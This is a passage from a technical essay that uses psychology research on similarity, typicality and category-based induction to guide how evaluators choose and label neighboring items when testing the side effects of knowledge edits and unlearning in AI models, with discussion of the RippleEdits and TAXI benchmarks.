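s(a, b) = f(A∩B) / [f(A∩B) + αf(A−B) + βf(B−A)].

With the same weights, the penguin's similarity to the robin is 3/4.4, or 0.68, and the robin's similarity to the penguin is 3/5.6, or 0.54. If α and β are both 1, the formula divides the number of shared features by the number of features that either bird has, which gives 3/7, or 0.43, in both directions.

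### Neighborhoods that don't mirror each other

On a map with a fixed cutoff, if the penguin is in the robin's neighborhood, the robin is also in the penguin's. The contrast model allows one to be in the other's neighborhood without the reverse. Suppose a designer asks people how similar each candidate is to the target and keeps candidates that score above 1. Penguins score 1.6 and enter the test when the edit concerns robins, but robins score 0.4 and stay out when the edit concerns penguins. If the designer instead asks how similar the target is to each candidate, both results reverse.

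Some current rules for choosing neighbors are asymmetric, such as the one based on a page's outgoing links. A designer who collects directional ratings would have to choose a direction and report it. Neither direction is obviously right for predicting side effects, because only experiments on modified models can show whether an edit to robins damages knowledge of penguins more than an edit to penguins damages knowledge of robins.

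### The evidence for asymmetry

Tversky and Itamar Gati tested the prediction on Israeli students with 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent, such as China and North Korea. Of 69 students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two other groups of 77 students then rated the similarity of each pair on a 20-point scale, with the countries in opposite orders. *Studies of Similarity* reports that ratings were 0.42 points higher on average when the prominent country came second. The effect was about 1.1 points for North Korea and China, close to zero for Poland and the Soviet Union, and reversed for the Philippines and Japan.

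Asymmetries also appeared when people made quick perceptual judgments. In an experiment by Yoav Cohen and Tversky, 32 people saw two block letters, each for about a millisecond, and decided whether they were the same. One letter, the standard, stayed fixed for a block of trials while the other varied. People wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard contained the other letter, as E contains F, and 12.4% of the time when the other letter contained the standard. Tversky found a similar pattern in older data on Morse code. In 336 of 555 comparisons between signals of different lengths, people confused the two more often when the shorter signal came first, and in 181 they confused them more often when the longer one did.

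### Can a map explain the asymmetries?

The psychologist Carol Krumhansl proposed in 1978 that a map could produce asymmetries if it took account of crowding. Corter (1987), in *Similarity, Confusability, and the Density Hypothesis*, gives one form of this proposal:

d′(x, y) = d(x, y) + αD(x) + βD(y).

Here d(x, y) is the ordinary distance on the map, and D(x) measures how crowded the area around x is, for example as the number of items within a certain radius. The idea is that people make finer distinctions where there are many similar items, so items in crowded areas seem less alike. Suppose a robin and a penguin are 5 apart, and the robin has four close neighbors while the penguin has one. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the corrected distance is 8.4 from robin to penguin and 6.6 from penguin to robin. The asymmetry is in the same direction as the contrast model's.

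Krumhansl's evidence came from reanalyzing existing data, in which items in crowded areas often differed in other ways too, such as being more typical. Corter therefore varied the crowding directly. In one experiment, 51 students rated the similarity of ellipses. All of them saw the same nine, plus three more that closely resembled one of two targets. If crowding mattered, a target should have been rated less similar to the other ellipses when the extra three surrounded it, but Corter found a small difference in the opposite direction. Crowding also had no effect in four other experiments with ratings or same-different judgments. It affected only a task in which people identified single items, which Corter attributes to how people choose among possible answers.

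Another defense is that asymmetries come from response bias. Robert Nosofsky argued in 1991 that judgments can be asymmetric even if similarity itself is symmetric, because people are biased toward particular items. For example, people asked for a word that goes with "leopard" say "tiger" more often than the reverse, perhaps only because "tiger" is a more common word. Tversky accepted that this bias could matter when people have to produce an answer, but thought it less likely to matter when they see both items. If a designer asked people to name a target's neighbors, the bias would put famous items on too many lists, as happens when designers rank candidates by page views.

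The most damaging evidence is that the asymmetry in ratings is hard to reproduce. Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, had 84 students rate pairs of animals and countries on a 9-point scale. When the list contained only animals and countries, animal pairs averaged 4.88 in both directions. Country pairs averaged 5.48 with the prominent country second and 5.39 with it first, not a reliable difference. Asking about similarity "with respect to size" didn't produce an asymmetry either. In a larger experiment, 261 students rated 30 pairs of words for similarity or difference, and prominence again did not predict any asymmetry.

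An asymmetry appeared only when each person rated a pair in one direction and then immediately in the other. The average rating was 4.22 with the prominent item second and 3.97 with it first. People who see both questions together may infer that their answers should differ. However, the students' lists of features depended on direction. When judging similarity in the larger experiment, they listed an average of 57.1 distinctive features for the subject of a comparison and 51.1 for the other item, as the contrast model would suggest.

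A designer who uses ratings therefore probably loses little by averaging the two directions, as Marjieh and colleagues did with their enzyme judgments. Asymmetry matters more if the designer asks people to name similar items or computes similarity from lists of features with unequal weights.

### Jamaica, Cuba and Russia

Tversky also questioned the triangle inequality, which keeps two items from being far apart if both are close to a third. In his counterexample, based on an idea from William James, Jamaica was similar to Cuba because they are near each other, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia were not similar at all. He collected no ratings for this example.

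The example is hard to turn into a test of the triangle inequality. Suppose people rate the dissimilarity of Jamaica and Cuba as 1, of Cuba and Russia as 1, and of Jamaica and Russia as 5. These ratings violate the inequality, because 5 is more than 1 + 1. But if the rating scale has no true zero, a researcher can add 3 to every rating, which removes the violation because 8 equals 4 + 4. Corter points out that a large enough constant will always remove the violation, although it may be implausibly large compared with the ratings.

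Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, got around the problem by using Shepard's law to link similarity and distance. If similarity is exp(−d), adding distances is the same as multiplying similarities, so the triangle inequality becomes

s(a, c) ≥ s(a, b) × s(b, c).

For example, ratings of 7, 7 and 2 on a 9-point scale would become similarities of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.125. The product of the first two is 0.56, well above 0.125, so these ratings break the rule.

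They collected ratings for 19 sets of three countries and 21 sets of other things, chosen because violations of the triangle inequality seemed likely. About a quarter of all possible combinations of three ratings violate it, so they looked for sets in which significantly more than 25% of people gave ratings that did. They found four such sets of countries and ten of the other things. For Jamaica, Cuba and Russia, 41.4% of the 191 people whose ratings they kept violated the inequality, as did 59.4% of 197 people for razor, knife and fork. After the researchers excluded responses that made a violation impossible, only three sets of countries had significantly more violations than expected, which was no longer clearly more sets than chance would produce. For the other things, the number of sets rose to 14. People can therefore violate the inequality, but the study doesn't show how often they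 do so with items that weren't chosen to produce violations.

The usual geometric explanation is that people attend to different dimensions in different comparisons. They compare Jamaica with Cuba by location, and Cuba with Russia by politics. Krumhansl's and Nosofsky's models can both accommodate such shifts, but Yearsley and colleagues object that neither predicts them. They make a similar criticism of the contrast model, whose weights researchers can also adjust after seeing the data.

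Designers therefore shouldn't extend a neighborhood by adding the neighbors of its neighbors. Starting from "razor", this method would reach "fork" through "knife", although few people would call a fork similar to a razor. A map can introduce the same error, because if the knife is close to both the razor and the fork, the razor and fork must be fairly close to each other too.

### How other items change similarity

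A single distance also implies that the most similar pairs are the least different. Tversky and Gati asked 30 students which of two pairs of countries was more similar, and another 30 which was more different. In the first group, 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal as more similar, and in the second, 70% chose the Germanys as more different. The contrast model explains this by giving shared features more weight when people judge similarity than when they judge difference. The students knew more about the two Germanys, so they could think of more shared features and more distinctive ones. Because people doing the odd-one-out task choose the item least like the others, they may pay more attention to distinctive features than they would when rating similarity.

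Tversky also argued that features matter more when they help people sort the items in front of them, which he called the diagnosticity principle. In one test, two groups of 35 students chose the country most similar to Austria from sets of three that differed in only one country.

| Third country in the set | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary | Chose the third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
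| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Tversky argued that Poland and Hungary, then both communist, made people think of political systems, so they grouped Austria with Sweden, while Norway and Sweden made people think of geography, so they grouped Austria with Hungary. Over 20 such comparisons, choices shifted by an average of 9 percentage points.

But some of this shift could be vote-splitting, an objection Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) raised in *Respects for Similarity*. People who think Austria resembles a Nordic country have to choose Sweden in the first set, but can choose Sweden or Norway in the second. Sweden received 49% of the choices in the first set, and Sweden and Norway together received 40% in the second, so vote-splitting could account for most of Sweden's 35-point fall without any change in how similar people thought the countries were.

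In *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, Evers and Lakens (2014) repeated Tversky's experiments with larger samples and a plan registered in advance. They also asked people to rank all the options. If the third country changes similarity, it should change how often people rank Sweden above Hungary, while vote-splitting should not. The original choice task gave an average effect of 4.75%. The rankings showed no sign of an effect beyond vote-splitting. *Features of similarity*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, reports the remaining effect as a nonsignificant 0.41%.

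Other context effects can't come from vote-splitting. In *Similarity in context*, Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt (1997) showed 58 students a wedge-shaped figure and asked which of two others was more similar to it. The figures varied in angle, size and color, and the students tended to judge by whichever dimension separated the two options most clearly. Many therefore judged B more similar than A, C more similar than B, and A more similar than C, which no fixed set of distances from the wedge-shaped figure can reproduce. Such circular judgments are probably rarer in ordinary use, because the researchers had adjusted the figures until all three dimensions mattered about equally to each student.

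Ratings shift with context too. Medin and colleagues asked 63 students to rate the similarity of pairs of words on a 9-point scale, sometimes separately and sometimes with two pairs on the screen together. When the pairs appeared separately, the students rated "sunrise" as less similar to "sunset" (4.6) than to "sunbeam" (5.2). When the pairs appeared together, the order reversed, with 6.4 for "sunset" and 5.7 for "sunbeam". People seem to focus on how opposites differ when they see only those two words, and to notice what the opposites have in common when they also see a third. Complete reversals occurred in only 4 of the 38 sets of words, though.

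The rest of the list can matter even if people see one pair at a time. Tversky found that neighboring countries such as Italy and Switzerland received higher similarity ratings when the list mixed European and American pairs than when every pair came from the same continent. On a list of European countries, being European doesn't distinguish anything, so people give it less weight. A designer who compares neighborhoods across targets should use the same mix of items for each target. If one team rates the lynx on a list of cats and another rates it on a list of animals and buildings, their scores aren't comparable. The THINGS similarities partly avoid this problem by averaging over every possible third object, but that average context may not suit a particular target.

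### Feature norms

A designer needs the features of each item to use the contrast model. Tversky tested whether people could supply them. He gave 40 students 70 seconds per vehicle to list the features of 12 vehicles, such as a bus, a raft and an elevator, and had 48 others rate the similarity of all 66 pairs. The students listed 324 features, 100 of which applied to more than one vehicle. The number of features two vehicles shared correlated with their rated similarity at 0.68. Adding the number of distinctive features raised the correlation to 0.72.

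Predictions improved when Tversky also counted how many people had named each feature. He measured the shared features of two vehicles as

f(A∩B) = Σ X_a X_b / N_X,

where X_a and X_b are the proportions of people who named feature X for each vehicle, and N_X is the number of vehicles that have the feature. If half of the students named wheels for both the car and the bus, and five vehicles had wheels, that feature would add 0.5 × 0.5 / 5 = 0.05. A feature that only the car and the bus had would add 0.125, because it says more about what sets them apart from the other vehicles. With frequencies included, shared and distinctive features together correlated with the ratings at 0.87. This came entirely from the lists, without fitting any weights for individual features to the ratings.

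Feature norms apply the same method to many more concepts. The best-known set, which Ken McRae and colleagues published in 2005, covers 541 living and nonliving things. Thirty people described each one, and the norms include the features that at least five of them named. The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) at Cambridge later published norms for 638 concepts and kept features that as few as two people had named. Designers can compute similarities from these lists and see which features produced them. For a cup and a mug, they might find that both hold liquid and have a handle. But like the THINGS collection, the norms describe everyday concepts, so they don't include the Eiffel Tower or Benedetto Varchi.

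Feature lists also leave out much of what people know. Medin and colleagues informally asked people to list properties of candy bars, and nobody mentioned that movie theaters sell them. When people compared candy bars with popcorn, this was by far the most common answer. A similarity score computed from separate lists would miss this connection, so a low score is weak evidence that two things are unrelated. One remedy is to ask people what each candidate has in common with the target, although this takes a separate question for every pair. People may also name a feature often because it is easy to put into words, even if it has little effect on similarity, as Tversky noted.

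Sometimes the comparison determines what the features are. Medin and colleagues showed 24 students pairs of drawings, some of which included an ambiguous figure that could have either three or four prongs. Students who saw it next to a clear three-pronged figure tended to say it had three prongs, and those who saw it next to a four-pronged figure tended to say it had four. Shanon (1988) argues in *On the similarity of features* that nobody can list an item's features before comparing it with anything, because people identify features by noticing similarities. In one of his examples, several aunts look at a newborn and each sees the features of a different ancestor. If this is right, feature norms record the comparisons people happened to have in mind when they wrote their lists.

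### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had already made a more general objection in a 1972 essay, available in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (Goodman, 2020). He argues that if similarity means having properties in common, any two things are equally similar. Suppose a world contains only a cat, a lynx and a lighthouse, and membership in any group counts as a property. The cat and the lynx share two properties, because both belong to the group of those two animals and to the group of all three things. The cat and the lighthouse also share two, because they belong to the group of just those two and to the group of all three. In a world of n things, any two share exactly 2^(n−2) properties.

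Goodman argues that counting only the important properties does not solve the problem, because importance depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander might compare suitcases by shape and color, the pilot by weight, and the owners by destination. He also argues that the word "similar" becomes unnecessary once someone names the relevant property. Saying that two suitcases are similar in being red means only that both are red.

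This objection applies to the contrast model. If every property counts equally, the model gives every pair the same similarity, so its useful predictions all depend on which features people select and how much weight f gives them. Tversky acknowledges that people extract a limited list of relevant features before they compare objects, but his formula doesn't explain how they select those features.

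Medin and colleagues accept that similarity is very flexible but deny that it is arbitrary. They argue that comparing two items narrows down which respects are relevant. People look for correspondences between the items' parts and relations, and when they notice a property of one item, they check whether the other has it too. The candy bars and the pronged figure are examples. Context also changes similarity predictably. For instance, people judge a snake and a raccoon to be more similar if someone has mentioned pets.

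They also argue that Goodman overlooks how people combine properties. Most similarity judgments draw on several properties at once, and how people integrate them affects the result. A general statement that two snakes are similar is useful because it suggests they may share properties nobody has checked yet, such as being venomous. Designers of side-effect tests need something close to this, since they want to know where an unexpected change might appear.

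Medin and colleagues' reply makes a good case for similarity as an explanation of how people think. But it doesn't provide a similarity score for two items that holds in every context, and it means developers also have to choose whose judgments to use. The reply cites research in which novices grouped physics problems by surface features and experts grouped them by underlying principles. If developers want a model to unlearn a topic in physics, the two groups would probably choose different neighbors to test for side effects.

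A designer therefore has to tell raters in what respect to compare items, as SimLex-999 and PiCS did. CounterFact's rule is also explicit. In the contrast model's terms, it gives all the weight to one shared feature, such as being in Paris. The Eiffel Tower would have quite different neighbors if items were compared in another respect.

| Respect | Close to the Eiffel Tower | Not close |
|---|---|---|
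| Location | The Louvre | Tokyo Tower |
| Appearance | Tokyo Tower | The Louvre |
| Engineer | The Statue of Liberty, whose iron frame Gustave Eiffel designed | Tokyo Tower |

The type of intervention suggests which respect of similarity to try first. An edit to the tower's location might spread to other facts about location, and erasing the tower from an image generator might affect things that look like it. These are only guesses, so a designer would do better to collect separate ratings for several respects and test which ones predict the damage. A single rating of overall similarity would mix the respects in unknown proportions, so the designer couldn't tell which of them was the reason for including an item in the test.

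## What do typicality and induction studies say about which category members to test?

A similarity rating compares two items, but many interventions concern a category or one of its members. A developer may want an image generator to stop drawing birds, or may correct a fact about robins in a language model and then check whether it still answers questions about other birds correctly. A test can include only some of the thousands of bird species. Psychologists have studied two judgments relevant to choosing them. One is typicality, or how good an example of its category an item is. The other is induction, in which people learn that one member of a category has a property and judge whether other members have it too.

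### Typicality ratings

Eleanor Rosch developed the standard method for rating typicality in the 1970s. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) asked students to rate how well each item represented its category, from 1 for a very good example to 7 for a very poor one. They explained that an orange-red is still red but a worse example of red than a true red, and that a Pekingese is a less "doggy" dog than a retriever. They also told students not to confuse this with liking, since someone may prefer to own a Pekingese.

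*Prototypicality norms for 28 semantic categories* (Uyeda and Mandler, 1980) used the same scale for 840 words, 30 in each category, with 50 students rating each list. Among birds, doves averaged 2.04 and robins 2.16, while chickens averaged 4.32 and vultures 4.74. Most categories contain common nouns, such as fruits and tools. A few contain names, such as countries and American states, but there are no categories for historians or towers.

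Designers could fill such gaps with fairly little effort. Rating 30 historians for typicality takes 30 judgments per person, while rating the similarity of every pair would take 435.

### Family resemblance

Rosch and Mervis also wanted to know why some members of a category are more typical than others. They drew on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that the things a word refers to need not all share a feature. Each may instead have something in common with some of the others, as relatives do.

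To test this, Rosch and Mervis had 400 students list the attributes of 120 items, 20 from each of six categories. Twenty students described each item, with 90 seconds to do so. Two judges then deleted attributes that were obviously false and credited items with attributes that were obviously true of them but that nobody had happened to list. The family resemblance score of an item x is

R(x) = Σ n_a, summed over all the attributes a of x,

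where n_a is the number of items in the category, from 1 to 20, that have attribute a. Suppose cars carry people, as do 17 of the 20 vehicles, and have wheels, as do 12, and an engine, as do 10. Their score is 39. If elevators carry people but otherwise have only cables, which one other vehicle has, and a shaft, which none has, they score 17 + 2 + 1 = 20.

The ranking of items by this score closely matched their ranking by typicality, with correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. No category had more than one attribute that applied to all 20 items, but the five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, and the five least typical had 2. Typical items also belonged less strongly to other categories. When another 400 students named three categories for each item, the designated category was more dominant for more typical items, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.83.

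Family resemblance doesn't explain every case of typicality. A tent is typical camping equipment because it provides shelter and is easy to carry, even though it has little in common with a flashlight or a grill. Some unlearning targets may also group facts by their use, such as "knowledge that would help someone make a weapon". For these targets, a count of shared features could be a poor guide to which facts are central.

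### How far do people agree?

Average typicality ratings are very stable. When Uyeda and Mandler randomly split their raters into two halves, the halves' average ratings correlated at 0.98. For the ten categories Rosch had also covered, their ratings correlated with hers at 0.89 on average, although the correlation for birds was only 0.71.

Individuals agree much less than group averages do. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou reported in 1987 that two people's ratings typically correlate at 0.3 to 0.6. Group averages agree more because averaging cancels out much of what is peculiar to each rater. If any two people's ratings correlate at r, the averages of two groups of k people should correlate at kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]. With r = 0.45 and 25 people in each group, this is 0.95. One developer's idea of a typical bird is therefore a poor substitute for the average of 50 people's ratings.

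People also disagree about what belongs to a category. *Natural categories* (1978) describes an experiment in which 30 students judged, for 540 pairs of an item and a category, whether the item belonged to the category. They did this in two separate sessions. They agreed that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not, but for items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often contradicted their own earlier answers. If developers remove "furniture" from a model, it is unclear whether bookends should go too, so testing the model on bookends can't show whether the removal was accurate.

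The norms also depend on where the raters live. The students in San Diego rated California as the best example of a state, at 1.34, and Delaware as the worst of the 30, at 4.28. *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model* (Gupta, Haarer and colleagues, 2025) compared norms from the United States, France, Portugal, Germany and Spain, in which people listed members of a category and an item counted as more typical if more people named it. Averaged over eight categories, the correlations between countries ranged from 0.25 to 0.71. The median correlation was 0.79 for sports but 0.15 for vegetables and −0.11 for professions. Some of this disagreement may come from the data, since only 6 to 15 items per category appeared in all five sets, and the Portuguese norms came from children. *Category Norms as a Function of Culture and Age* (Yoon, Feinberg and colleagues,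 2004) covers more categories, with responses to 105 of them from younger and older adults in China and the United States.

### Typical, similar or merely common?

Two items can be equally typical of a category without being similar to each other. Chickens and vultures, for example, are about equally typical birds, but few people would call them alike. Rosch and Mervis showed how typicality and similarity are related. For five of their categories, 15 people rated the similarity of every pair of items, and Rosch and Mervis used multidimensional scaling to turn the ratings into a map. Items with higher family resemblance tended to be closer to the center of the map, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.95.

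Typical members therefore tend to be similar to one another, while atypical members may be very different from one another. One atypical bird can't represent other atypical birds, because a penguin and a vulture, for example, are unusual in different ways. Typical members also aren't always the most similar to the target. A robin is a more typical bird than an albatross but is probably less similar to a penguin.

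Typicality also differs from frequency. "Chicken" is a common word, but a chicken is a poor example of a bird. In Uyeda and Mandler's data, typicality had an average correlation of only 0.20 with how often a word appears in written English, partly because word counts combine different meanings. The count for "orange", for example, includes the fruit, the color and the tree. Typicality correlated more strongly, at 0.55, with how often people name an item when they list members of a category. A designer who picks well-known birds by page views or word counts will therefore include some atypical birds and miss some typical ones.

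### From robins to other birds

In 1975 the psychologist Lance Rips asked people to imagine an island where every animal of one species had caught a new disease, and to estimate how many animals of the other species had it. People gave higher estimates for species similar to the infected one, and higher estimates overall if the infected species was typical. For example, they thought a disease in robins was more likely to affect other birds than a disease in ducks was.

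Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues (1990), in *Category-based induction*, turned these two influences into a formula, which psychologists call the similarity-coverage model. It applies to arguments such as "Grizzly bears love onions, therefore all bears love onions". The categories in the premises are the ones that people learn about, and the category in the conclusion is the one that they have to judge. The strength of the argument is

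strength = α · sim(P, C) + (1 − α) · cov(P, G).

Here P is the set of premise categories and C is the conclusion category. The first term, sim(P, C), is the similarity between C and the premise category most like it. G is the smallest category, such as birds, that includes all the premise and conclusion categories. The coverage, cov(P, G), is the average, over all members of G, of each member's similarity to the premise category most like it. The weight α lies between 0 and 1.

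As an example, suppose there are only four kinds of bird, with these similarities:

| | Robin | Sparrow | Eagle | Penguin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Sparrow | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Eagle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Penguin | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |

The robin's coverage of birds is (1 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2)/4, or 0.65, and the penguin's is 0.43. When the conclusion is about all birds, both terms of the formula equal the coverage. People should therefore find an argument from robins to all birds more convincing than one from penguins, which is the typicality effect.

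The model also predicts a diversity effect, meaning that evidence from two dissimilar birds should support a conclusion about all birds better than evidence from two similar ones. Robins and sparrows together have a coverage of 0.68, only slightly higher than robins alone, because the two are so similar. Robins and penguins together have a coverage of 0.85.

An argument from one category member to another can be stronger than the reverse argument. With α at 0.5, arguing from robins to penguins has a strength of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.65, or 0.43, while arguing from penguins to robins has a strength of 0.31. The similarity of robins and penguins is 0.2 in both directions, so the asymmetry comes entirely from coverage. Inferences may therefore be asymmetric even though the evidence for asymmetric similarity ratings is weak.

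*A Relevance Theory of Induction* reviews the similarity-coverage model and a 1993 model by Steven Sloman, which can make similar predictions without using categories. In a simplified version of Sloman's model, the strength of an argument is the share of the conclusion category's features that the premise category also has. In the earlier feature lists, penguins have four features and robins have six, with three in common, so the strength is 3/4 from robins to penguins and 3/6 from penguins to robins. The asymmetry is in the same direction, but here it arises because robins have more features to match.

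### Causes instead of similarity

Both models assume that the property doesn't matter, which is reasonable if people know nothing about it. When they do know something, they often reason from causes. If cats carry a newly discovered gene, lynxes probably carry it too, but if the discovery is a disease, mice may be the better guess, because cats eat mice and could catch it from them. A model that uses the same similarities for every property can't produce both answers.

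According to *A Relevance Theory of Induction*, people look for whatever makes the premises relevant to the conclusion, and a causal link can outweigh similarity. The direction of the link also matters. Because lions eat gazelles, a substance found in gazelles is likely to turn up in lions, but finding one in lions is weaker evidence that gazelles have it.

Similarity could be measured differently for each kind of property, such as by shared ancestry for genes and shared habitat for diseases. This would help with cats and lynxes, but a symmetric measure still couldn't explain why the inference from gazelles to lions is stronger than the reverse. Some later models therefore use a family tree for genes and a food web for diseases, and calculate how likely a property is to pass along each one.

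Researchers disagree partly about which cases a theory of induction should explain. Similarity predicts people's inferences well when a property is unfamiliar, but people rely on causal knowledge when they can think of a mechanism. Developers usually know what property they are changing, so they can't assume that the most similar items are the ones whose answers ought to change.

### Where a change might spread and where it should

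Suppose developers edit a model so that it states that all robins carry a certain virus. It follows that some birds carry the virus. Anyone who learned this about robins would also reasonably think sparrows more likely to carry it, although that doesn't follow logically. The edit has nothing to do with what sparrows eat, even though sparrows are very similar to robins.

A set of similar birds would include sparrows, but it wouldn't show whether the edit should affect them. Similarity may help predict where a change could spread by accident, but developers have to use the meaning of the edit to decide where it should spread. Some facts that should change aren't similar to the target at all. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the answer to a question about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records has to change, because Prince founded the company.

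### RippleEdits

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built the benchmark RippleEdits to test such consequences. It has 4,000 edits, each with about 19 to 27 test questions. The researchers chose 54 relations, such as "sibling" and "mother", listed by hand which other relations depend on each one, and wrote rules for working out the new answers. For example, if an edit gives Prince a new brother, the brother must have Prince as a sibling.

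Four of the six kinds of test cover must-change items. One checks the edit's logical consequences, two use questions that combine the edit with another fact, and one checks whether the edit still holds under another of the subject's names. The other two kinds cover must-stay items. After an edit gives Prince a brother, his existing sister should still be his sister, and unrelated facts about him should stay the same.

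The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-2 XL on four of the tests. MEND trains a second network to turn an ordinary training update into a more local edit.

| Test | Should the answer change? | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other facts about the subject | No | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |
| Logical consequences | Yes | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Facts about the new answer, such as the new brother's profession | Yes | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
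| Facts that lead to the subject, such as the siblings of a company's founder | Yes | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |

Cohen and colleagues tested only successful edits, and only questions the model had the knowledge to answer before the edit. The first row therefore means that the edits destroyed, on average, more than 60% of the tested facts the model had known about the subject. Across the models and data, the three methods averaged between 38 and 66 over all the tests.

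In most errors, the edit had changed the model's response about the related fact, but the new response was useless. Of 200 errors that the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA made after ROME edits, it gave the old answer in 20.5%, declined to answer in 45%, and gave a wrong or unrelated answer in 34.5%. A score based only on whether the old answer has disappeared would count the last two kinds of error as successes.

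The models did better when the researchers left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". This beat ROME by 29 points for LLaMA and by more than 10 for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. The models could therefore often work out the consequences of a fact they had just read, but they did this less well when ROME had edited the fact into their weights.

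The hand-written rules also show that items are hard to label. In one example, Cohen and colleagues say that Prince's mother should stay the same when he gains a sibling. Elsewhere they describe a rule that gives a person the same mother as their sibling, which would change Prince's mother if the new sibling had a different one. The correct label depends on whether half-siblings count as siblings. Cohen and colleagues also leave out facts further from the edit, such as whether a new capital for France changes the population of Poland, partly because it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts should change.

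### TAXI

*TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) tested something closer to category-based induction. It moved a subject to a new category and checked whether the model updated the subject's properties to match. If a model learns that a Siamese is a kind of dog, it should say that a Siamese barks. It should still say that a Siamese has four legs, since both cats and dogs do. TAXI contains 976 such edits, covering 164 subjects in 41 categories of animals, plants, foods, drinks, instruments and vehicles.

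Properties that differ between the two categories are must-change items, and the researchers call the score on them consistency. Properties the categories share are must-stay items, and their score is called invariance. The edit mentions only the new category. All the questions are multiple-choice, and random guessing would score about 0.25. The table gives the share of correct answers for Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and for 19 people who answered a sample of the same questions.

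| | Unedited | Fine-tuning | ROME | Fact in the prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New category | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.00 | Not tested |
| Must-change properties | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Must-stay properties | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Fine-tuning taught the model the new category almost perfectly, but the model still scored no better than chance on the properties that should have changed with the category. ROME did better, scoring half as high as the human participants. The participants had an advantage because their instructions said that a subject inherits the properties of its new category and gave an example, so their scores mainly confirm that the questions have clear answers.

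Powell and colleagues also compared typical with atypical subjects. With ROME, the must-change score was 0.40 for typical subjects and 0.45 for atypical ones, and the differences were smaller for the other two methods. But they chose the typical subjects by popularity and checked their choices against Google searches and word counts, where the typical names appeared about ten times as often. Typicality and word frequency are only weakly related, so this comparison is evidence about familiar and rare names and doesn't test the effect of typicality itself. The property questions also cover only the subject that the edit moved to a new category. They can test whether the edited model predicts that a Siamese barks, but not whether it now predicts that Persian cats bark too.

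The scores on both benchmarks come from models that are several generations old. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) is a more recent paper that also studies questions that combine an edit with other facts.

### Choosing and labeling the items

Testing a sample of birds is a kind of induction. A designer who finds that robins and sparrows are undamaged wants to conclude that other birds are too, and the coverage term measures how well the sample supports that conclusion. In the example with four birds, the pairs with the highest coverage are a penguin with either a robin or a sparrow, at 0.85. An eagle with a penguin scores 0.75, and a robin with a sparrow scores 0.68. A good sample therefore needs both typical members, which resemble many others, and atypical ones, which resemble nothing else in the sample. This argument assumes that similar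 items suffer similar damage.

Designers should also report results for typical and atypical items separately. If 90 typical items lose 2 points each and 10 atypical items lose 30 each, the average loss is only 4.8 points, which hides the serious damage to the atypical items. A similar pattern occurs in people with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of concepts. They tend to lose the atypical members and features of a category first. When they draw animals from memory, they may leave out a camel's hump or give a duck four legs. A network may not fail in the same way, but a test with only typical items couldn't detect it if it did.

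Atypical members matter for must-change items too. After developers erase "bird" from an image generator, it may stop drawing robins but still draw penguins, so they have to test both.

Each item then needs a label. For the edit that gives robins a virus, the labels might look like this:

| Question | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do any birds carry the virus? | Must-change | Robins are birds |
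| What color are a robin's eggs? | Must-stay | The virus doesn't affect it |
| What do sparrows eat? | Must-stay, typical member | The edit isn't about sparrows or food |
| Can penguins fly? | Must-stay, atypical member | The edit isn't about penguins or flight |
| Do sparrows carry the virus? | Depends on the purpose of the edit | Likely by similarity, but not implied |
| Do cats carry the virus? | Depends on the purpose of the edit | Cats eat robins, but may not catch it |

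A developer who wants to change a single stored fact could label the last two questions must-stay. One who wants the model to reason about new evidence might accept a more cautious answer than before, and should then leave these questions out of both scores. Either choice is defensible if made before running the test, because a developer who labels the items afterwards can excuse any unexpected change as a sensible inference.

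## Can WordNet and similar ontologies define the neighborhood?

An ontology is a database of concepts and the relations between them, such as the fact that a robin is a kind of bird. A designer can use one to list a category's members as neighbors without asking anyone for ratings. Language researchers most often use WordNet, which covers English words. Princeton researchers started it in the 1980s as a model of how people organize meanings, which is a reason to consider it as a substitute for human judgments.

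### Synsets and links

The basic unit of WordNet is the synset, a set of words that share one meaning. "Car" and "automobile" belong to the same synset, while "club" belongs to several, because it can mean an association, a playing card or a stick. Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs have separate networks. *Learning Graph Embeddings from WordNet-based Similarity Measures* (Kutuzov, Dorgham and colleagues, 2018) uses the 82,115 noun synsets.

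*Evaluating WordNet-based Measures of Lexical Semantic Relatedness* (Budanitsky and Hirst, 2006) reports that is-a links make up nearly 80% of the relations in WordNet's noun network. Following these links upward from "rooster" leads through poultry, birds, animals and living things to "entity", near the top. Part-of links connect a component to a whole (a wheel to a car), a member to its group, or a substance to what contains it. A few links connect opposites.

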